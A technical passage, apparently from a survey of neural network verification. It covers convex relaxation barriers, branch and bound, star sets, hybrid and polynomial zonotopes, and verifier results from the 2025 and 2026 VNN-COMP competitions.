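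The inequality also defines a face of the neuron's convex hull over its whole input vector. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe this hull as a tightened single-neuron relaxation. The impossibility theorem therefore applies only to relaxations that treat each neuron as a function of its own pre-activation.

A network can compute the maximum of d inputs in stages, comparing the largest value so far with the next input. These two values vary independently, so the joint bound stays exact at every stage.

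### The universal convex barrier

For a given network, the tightest convex relaxation of each layer may still not be enough. Mao and colleagues demonstrate this with two inputs in [−1, 1] and the hidden layer

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, with each absolute value written as the sum of two ReLUs.

The possible values of (u1, u2) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two segments that extend its legs to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On the triangle, the output is 2 − u1 − u2, which is at least 1 because u1 + u2 ≤ 1. On each segment, one coordinate is 0, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is 1.

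Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove this point, because they must be valid for every hidden value that the earlier enclosure allows. Every layer-by-layer convex relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0, so it cannot prove even that the output is at least 0.5.

The same weakness appears in the running example if a further layer computes |y1 − 0.5| + |y2 − 2|. The convex hull of (y1, y2) contains the surplus point (0.5, 2), so a layer-by-layer relaxation returns a lower bound of at most 0. The first layer's outputs all satisfy y1 + y2 ≤ 2 or y1 = 0, and the true minimum is 0.5. The hull was enough to prove P1, which is linear in y1 and y2, but not to prove that this minimum is positive. Tropical polyhedra are not convex in general, so the barrier does not apply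 to them, but without subdivision the tropical enclosure of this layer also contains (0.5, 2).

Mao and colleagues prove that layer-by-layer convex relaxations can have arbitrarily large error. For every input polytope with more than one point and every number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the lower bound from any such relaxation. Their proof multiplies the output layer's weights by a large constant, which also widens the true output range. A large absolute error therefore does not by itself mean the bound is poor.

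A separate theorem therefore shows that the computed range can also be arbitrarily many times as wide as the true range. A small network illustrates why. For x in [−1, 1], let the first layer compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x), where b always equals 1 − x. Then let the network output

a − max(0, 1 − b).

Since 1 − b = x, the network subtracts max(0, x) from itself and always outputs 0. The pairs (a, b) include (0, 2) and (1, 0), so their convex hull contains (0.5, 1), where the output formula gives 0.5. Every layer-by-layer convex relaxation therefore returns an upper bound of at least 0.5 for this network.

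### Relaxing several layers at once

A relaxation can also enclose several consecutive layers together. If it encloses the whole network, the tightest relaxation is the convex hull of the network's graph, and its bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues prove that for every fraction α < 1, there is a network of depth L for which even the tightest convex relaxation of every αL consecutive layers gives inexact bounds. The error can again be arbitrarily large.

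The proof inserts identity layers, which pass their values on unchanged. If affine maps and ReLU steps count as separate layers, the network with output |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| has five layers. Inserting 55 identity layers after the first ReLU step brings the total to 60. With α = 0.9, the relaxation can cover 54 consecutive layers, too few for any constraint to link the neurons before the inserted layers to those after them. The later layers receive only a convex set of possible values for (u1, u2). That set contains (1, 1), so the lower bound is again at most 0.

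A verifier could delete the identity layers and recover the original network. The layers inserted in the construction for sigmoid and tanh are harder to remove because they change most of the values that pass through them. This construction starts with two hidden vectors that the network can produce and whose midpoint it cannot. An affine map after each inserted activation returns these three points to their original positions. This is possible because, for example, tanh(0) is the midpoint of tanh(−c) and tanh(c). Sigmoid and tanh are both one-to-one, so the midpoint never becomes a value that the network can produce.

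Mao and colleagues call these results a universal convex barrier and have formalised all their proofs in Lean. They conclude that the barrier essentially rules out complete verifiers based solely on convex relaxation. The theorems support this conclusion only for relaxations that link a limited number of consecutive layers.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* gives an exact convex formulation of the whole verification problem. Like the semidefinite relaxation, it collects all products of the network's variables in a matrix. It represents each neuron by two non-negative variables, its output y and the difference y − s, where s is the pre-activation. The matrix must then be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ where each vector v has non-negative entries.

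The ReLU equation requires the products y(y − s) to sum to zero over these vectors. None of the products can be negative, so each must be zero, and every vector satisfies the ReLU equation individually. In a semidefinite relaxation, the vectors can have negative entries, so positive and negative products can cancel. Further constraints in the completely positive formulation make every vector satisfy the network's affine maps. This formulation is exact, but optimising over completely positive matrices is intractable, so verification remains hard.

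### Exact bounds by rewriting the network

A layer-by-layer relaxation can become exact if the network changes but its outputs on the given input set do not. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of an output y. Mao and colleagues add layers that compute

m + max(0, y − m) − max(0, y − n).

This clips y to the interval [m, n]. The true outputs already lie there, so they stay the same.

Let p and q be the outputs of the two new ReLUs. Since y − m exceeds y − n by n − m, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or increases the distance between them, 0 ≤ p − q ≤ n − m. A joint relaxation includes both inequalities, so the final bounds are exactly m and n, however loose the earlier layers' enclosures are. In the example with the surplus point (1, 1), the true range is [1, 2], and the new layers raise the false output of 0 to 1.

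This is not a practical algorithm, because the new layers contain the exact bounds that the verifier is trying to find. Guessing them does not help. Clipping at a guessed minimum ensures that the rewritten network never goes below it, but to draw a conclusion about the original network, the verifier must prove that clipping changed nothing. That is the original problem again. (Splitting the input set into suitable polytopes also gives exact bounds, without needing them in advance.)

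The construction shows that, for a given input polytope, every continuous piecewise-linear function has a network with exact joint bounds. Mao and colleagues present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, which they say cannot achieve it. But the impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues concerns whether one network can have exact bounds on every box, while the rewritten network only needs exact bounds on one input set chosen beforehand.

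For one fixed input set, even intervals can be exact. Nesting the two ReLUs gives

n − max(0, (n − m) − max(0, y − m)),

which also clips y to [m, n]. Interval propagation returns exactly [m, n] for this expression, even if its interval for y is far too wide. For the maximum of two inputs on [0, 1]², the expression is 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, y)), and its interval is [0, 1].

Joint relaxations still have an advantage for the maximum function. A network with one hidden layer computes it and has exact joint bounds on every box, whereas no ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds on every box. Neither paper settles whether every piecewise-linear function of several inputs has a network with exact layer-by-layer joint bounds on all boxes.

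### Worst cases and trained networks

The barrier theorems prove that convex enclosures give inexact bounds for some networks, but not that training tends to produce such networks. Their proofs use networks whose output over a hidden layer's convex hull is most extreme at a point that no input produces. In a trained network, the extreme over the hull may lie at or near a hidden value that some input does produce, and the bound would then be tight. Verification also doesn't need exact bounds if the property holds with enough slack.

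Measuring the effect on trained networks is difficult because the tightest joint relaxation of a wide layer takes far more computation than the linear programs Salman and colleagues used to measure the limit for single-neuron relaxations. PRIMA relaxes only small groups of neurons, so its results do not show how much precision the tightest relaxation of each layer would lose.

The theorems about functions also do not explain why provably robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. Hwang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the best ordinary networks reach over 99% accuracy and the best provably robust ones less than 63%. These figures are not directly comparable if the second counts only images whose label provably stays the same under every allowed change, as certified accuracy usually does.

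Mirman and colleagues argue that their impossibility theorem explains a similar gap. That seems too strong, because the theorem rules out exact interval bounds, while the approximation theorem allows bounds as close to exact as desired. Network size and training could also cause the gap. Baader and colleagues note that the leading methods for training provably robust networks use intervals, which restrict the network so strongly that accuracy suffers. Tighter relaxations allow more functions but make the training problem harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues suggest training with joint relaxations but leave practical algorithms to future work.

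## Splitting the problem and using unions of convex sets

The universal convex barrier applies when a layer-by-layer relaxation has to cover the whole input set at once. A verifier can avoid it by dividing the input set and enclosing the outputs of each part separately. Each enclosure is convex, but their union need not be, so the union can match the true output set exactly. However, the number of parts can double with every unstable neuron.

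### Branch and bound

Mao and colleagues describe branch and bound as currently the most effective approach to complete verification. It repeats four steps:

1. Use a convex relaxation to bound the quantity in the property over the current set of inputs.
2. If the bound proves the property, close this subproblem.
3. Otherwise, search for an input that violates the property. If one exists, the property is false and the search ends.
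4. If the search finds nothing, split the subproblem in two and repeat the steps for each half.

Proving the property on every subproblem proves it for the original problem. A split can halve the interval of one input or fix the sign of one unstable neuron's pre-activation s. In a sign split, one branch adds the constraint s ≤ 0 and sets the neuron's output to 0, and the other adds s ≥ 0 and sets the output to s, so neither branch needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. With k unstable neurons, sign splits produce at most 2^k subproblems, because once every sign is fixed, a linear program gives the exact bound and no further splitting is needed.

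In the running example, the triangle relaxations of the two neurons allow y1 − y2 to reach 0.75. Splitting neuron 1 removes this error completely:

- **h1 ≤ 0:** y1 is 0 and y2 is at least 0, so y1 − y2 ≤ 0.
- **h1 ≥ 0:** y1 is h1 and y2 is at least h2, so y1 − y2 ≤ h1 − h2 = −2 − 2x2 ≤ 0.

The verifier proves P1 in both branches. If it also recomputes the pre-activation intervals, it finds that neuron 2 is always on in the second branch. The two enclosures are then the triangle of area 1 and the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 3), and their union is the true output set.

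Splitting neuron 2 first takes more work. In the branch h2 ≥ 0, y1 − y2 can still reach 0.75 at the input (0, −1), so the verifier has to split neuron 1 as well. Verifiers therefore use scores to estimate which split will improve the bound most.

Splitting only the inputs never proves P1 with triangles. Some box always has (0, −1) as its lower left corner. If that box has side w, the bound there is w/2, which shrinks with the box but never reaches zero. Enough splitting would prove a property that holds with some slack.

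Backward substitution needs an extra step to benefit from a neuron split, because it ends by maximising over the whole input box. In the branch h1 ≥ 0, for example, y2 equals x1 + x2 + 1, which reaches 3 on the box, although its maximum in the branch is 2. Since h1 is non-negative there, adding βh1 to this expression for any β ≥ 0 gives another valid upper bound. With β = 1 the sum is 2x1, which is at most 2. The verifier α,β-CROWN extends α-CROWN with such multipliers.

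It also adds inequalities that cut away false solutions. In 2025, its developers introduced a method that discards parts of a subproblem where the property already holds. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers say this can more than halve the running time when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable.

Other tools split the problem differently. PyRAT splits the inputs of small problems and the neurons of larger ReLU networks, while CORA, the verifier developed by Koller and colleagues, splits both at once. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds an impossible combination of on/off states, it records the combination so that it can skip other branches containing it.

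### When a partition gives exact bounds

Fixing the sign of every neuron is sufficient for exact bounds, but with a tight relaxation, splitting can often stop sooner. Mao and colleagues give a condition for the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the convex hull of each whole layer. The smallest lower bound and largest upper bound over the pieces of the input set are exact if each piece is a convex polytope and its image is still a convex polytope after every hidden layer and the affine map that follows it.

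The proof is by induction on the layers, applied to each piece. If the set entering a layer is exact, the relaxation returns the convex hull of the layer's true image. When that image is convex, the hull equals the image, so the next layer also receives an exact set. The pieces don't have to cover every input, as long as together they produce every output. For example, the piece [0, 1] alone produces every output of |x| on [−1, 1].

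Splitting may require only a few pieces. In the running example with the further layer |y1 − 0.5| + |y2 − 2|, the barrier keeps the lower bound at or below 0 before splitting. Splitting neuron 1 gives two pieces whose images are the triangle and the segment. Both are convex, and the final output is a single number, so its image is an interval. The relaxation now returns the true minimum, 0.5, even though neuron 2 and several neurons in the new layer are still unstable.

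Mao and colleagues also call the condition necessary. This is true in the sense that if an intermediate image is not convex, some choice of later layers makes the bounds inexact. For a particular network, the bounds may still be exact. The output set of the running example is not convex, but its convex hull gives the exact ranges of y1 and y2.

### Counting the subproblems

To compare joint and single-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues define partition complexity as the number of closed subproblems at the end of branch and bound, taking the worst possible order of neuron splits. The task is to compute exact output bounds, so each method needs a rule for when a subproblem's bounds are certain to be exact:

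- With a single-neuron relaxation, the subproblem closes only when every neuron is stable.
- With the tightest joint relaxation, it closes as soon as the input region and its image after every layer are convex polytopes.

Under these rules, the joint method never has greater partition complexity than the single-neuron method. When all neurons are stable, every image is convex, so the joint method can always stop at least as early. Any sequence of joint splits can therefore be extended to a sequence of single-neuron splits with at least as many final pieces.

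The paper's discussion calls the joint method's complexity strictly lower, but the theorem allows equality. In the running example, the single-neuron rule always ends with three pieces. The joint rule ends with two if neuron 1 comes first and three if neuron 2 does, so in the worst order both methods have a complexity of 3.

The difference can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs in [0, 1] by comparing them in stages, the single-neuron method needs 2^(d−1) pieces, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, while the joint method needs one. The joint method is also much faster here because the number of constraints in its relaxation is only proportional to d.

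For other networks, using fewer pieces may not save time, because computing the hull of a wide layer can take exponential time. Testing whether an image is convex is also difficult, and the paper leaves a practical algorithm to future work. The single-neuron rule is also stricter than the one verifiers use. They close a subproblem once its bound proves the property, which is why two pieces with triangles were enough for P1.

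Some complete verifiers already use joint constraints, although in a much weaker form than the hull of a whole layer. Mao and colleagues say that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations for their subproblems, but their own list of multi-neuron relaxations includes the cutting-plane method in α,β-CROWN. They also cite a 2022 verifier by Ferrari and colleagues that performed better overall when it applied joint relaxations before branching.

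### Exact unions of star sets

A verifier can also propagate the pieces themselves through the network as star sets, which are affine images of polytopes. To apply one ReLU exactly, it splits the star set where the neuron's pre-activation is zero. On the negative side, it sets that neuron's entries in the centre and generators to zero. Each part gains one constraint but no new factors.

In the running example, neuron 1 splits the set in two, and neuron 2 then splits only the half where neuron 1 is off. This gives three star sets, one for each on/off pattern that occurs. The set with both neurons off contains only the origin and is redundant, but the verifier would need an extra test to detect that.

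Because the number of sets can grow exponentially, verifiers try looser enclosures first. NNV tests sample inputs for a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise star-set relaxations, and computes the exact union only if those fail. The star-set tool nnenum also works at several levels of precision.

When a property is false, an exact union can also be used to find every input that violates it. The factors are still the original inputs, so the constraints on an unsafe part of an output set describe exactly the inputs that produce it. Suppose the property for the running example were y2 ≥ y1 + 1. In the piece where both neurons are on, it fails exactly when x2 is below −0.5. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV can construct and plot the complete set of counterexample inputs this way.

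### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope represents many convex pieces in one description. It is a constrained zonotope in which some factors are binary. Each assignment of values to the binary factors gives one convex piece, which may be empty.

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation s in [l, u], let δ be 0 or 1 and let a, a′, b and b′ range over [0, 1]. The equations

s = la + ub,  a + a′ = 1 − δ,  b + b′ = δ

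and the output y = ub represent the ReLU exactly. If δ = 0, then b = 0, so s is at most 0 and y is 0. If δ = 1, then a = 0 and y = s. Each unstable neuron therefore adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations. (Rescaling gives every factor the usual range from −1 to 1.)

The size of the description grows linearly with the number of unstable neurons. The running example, with two inputs and two unstable neurons, needs 10 continuous factors, two binary factors and six equations. A network with 100 unstable neurons needs 100 binary factors and 400 continuous factors beyond those for the inputs, but the set they describe can have up to 2^100 convex pieces.

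The hard part is now answering questions about the set. Finding its largest value in a given direction requires solving a mixed-integer program, which may involve examining exponentially many combinations of the binary factors. As with the big-M encoding, letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation. A hybrid zonotope therefore contains the same information as a mixed-integer encoding of the network, but also represents the output set in a form that later operations can use.

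None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues mentions hybrid zonotopes, but several tools use the corresponding integer programs. α,β-CROWN solves them for smaller networks, and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass difficult subproblems to an integer solver.

### Keeping only some ReLUs exact

A partial integer encoding assigns binary variables to a few selected ReLUs and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. With k selected neurons, the solver has at most 2^k combinations of binary values to examine, regardless of how many other neurons are unstable. Any selection is sound because each neuron's constraints include all its true input-output pairs.

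The choice of neuron can matter more than the number. The table shows the running example with the original pre-activation intervals.

| ReLUs kept exact | Area of output enclosure | Bound on y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 | 2.375 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 1 | 1.375 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Adding a binary variable for neuron 1 is enough to prove P1, but adding one for neuron 2 instead leaves the bound unchanged. The two neurons' triangles have the same area, so ranking neurons by area, as kPoly does when it forms groups, would not single out neuron 1.

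An integer program can also tighten an early layer's pre-activation intervals before the verifier computes the final bound, as in kPoly and PRIMA.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope has a curved boundary instead of many flat pieces. The coefficient of each generator is either a single factor, such as β1, or a product of factors, such as β1² or β1β2. The verifier can compute the set's image under affine and polynomial maps exactly, but the ReLU is not a polynomial, so the verifier encloses it in a band around a polynomial.

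For s in [−1, 1], a quadratic gives

s/2 + s²/2 ≤ max(0, s) ≤ s/2 + s²/2 + 1/8.

The band has an area of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the triangle and 1 for an ordinary zonotope's parallelogram.

The quadratic terms also retain some of the relation between neurons. For y1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and y2 = max(0, x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], scaling the band to pre-activations in [−2, 2] gives

y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + (x1² + x2²)/2 + 1/2 ≤ 2.5.

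This removes half of the error of separate triangles, which give 3 when the true maximum is 2.

The description can grow quickly. A quadratic in 784 inputs has up to 308,505 terms, and each further quadratic ReLU enclosure doubles the degree, which reaches 32 after five layers. To keep the size manageable, a verifier has to merge small terms into independent error factors, which loses precision.

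Finding the exact range is also hard, because maximising a polynomial over a box is NP-hard in general. Bounding each term separately is fast but can be loose. For x − x² on [−1, 1], it gives an upper bound of 1, while the true maximum is 0.25. CORA's developers have published a polynomial-zonotope method for verifying networks and controllers, but their 2025 and 2026 competition entries used ordinary zonotopes.

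### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV and nnenum.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. The regular track contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, and the organisers scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. The table gives regular-track results from Ladner and colleagues for the top six tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier.

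| Tool | Main method | Proofs | Counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, cutting planes, splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Network abstraction, clause learning | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 1,149.5 |
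| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 878 | 898 | 1,055.5 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

The leading tools combine fast, fairly loose bounds with many splits on a GPU. The totals also reflect how many benchmarks each tool supported. For example, CORA has results for 13 and α,β-CROWN for 24. Vibecheck came second in its first year, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

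SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference is because it supported fewer benchmarks and ran on a machine without a GPU.

Individual benchmarks allow a closer comparison. The next table counts proofs only, and a dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | SuperSimple |
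|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 139 | 130 | 54 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 45 | 45 | – |
| Small-image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 8 | 0 | – |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 88 | 93 | 0 |

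On the collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT also found counterexamples to the other 47 properties, which settled the entire benchmark. Agate proved 85 of the benchmark's properties using plain intervals and repeated input splits, while SuperSimple proved 54 using much tighter bounds without splits. Because these networks have only five inputs, splitting the input region into many small boxes can make up for loose bounds. However, the two tools ran on different hardware, and Agate scored zero overall because a bug made its counterexamples invalid.

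SuperSimple's zero on CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence about splitting, because the benchmark's creators had removed images that plain CROWN could verify. NNV's count is also hard to interpret, because for large networks NNV can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, and the report doesn't identify the benchmarks on which it did.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest regular-track network has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified for it allow only one pixel of an image to change. The tool ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. For example, it can rewrite a stable value s as 2 + max(0, s − 2) − max(0, 2 − s), which introduces two unstable neurons if s ranges over [1, 3].

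Even networks trained to be verifiable can defeat branch and bound. Before the 2026 competition, one organiser ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six such image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds for each problem. It timed out on 2,994. For one CIFAR-10 network and a wider version of it, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the results were:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust | Timed out |
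|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has a lower proven accuracy than the standard network. If every unresolved property were true, however, 74.6% of the wider network's classifications would be both correct and robust, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Because of the timeouts, it is unclear which network is more robust.

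A completed search can also give a wrong answer. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They checked counterexamples by running the network in a fixed software environment, but rounding can still change the verdict when an output is very close to the boundary. Tools also earned points for correct answers even without a proof. SobolBox, for instance, samples and optimises outputs, and its reports that a property holds are not sound. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists.
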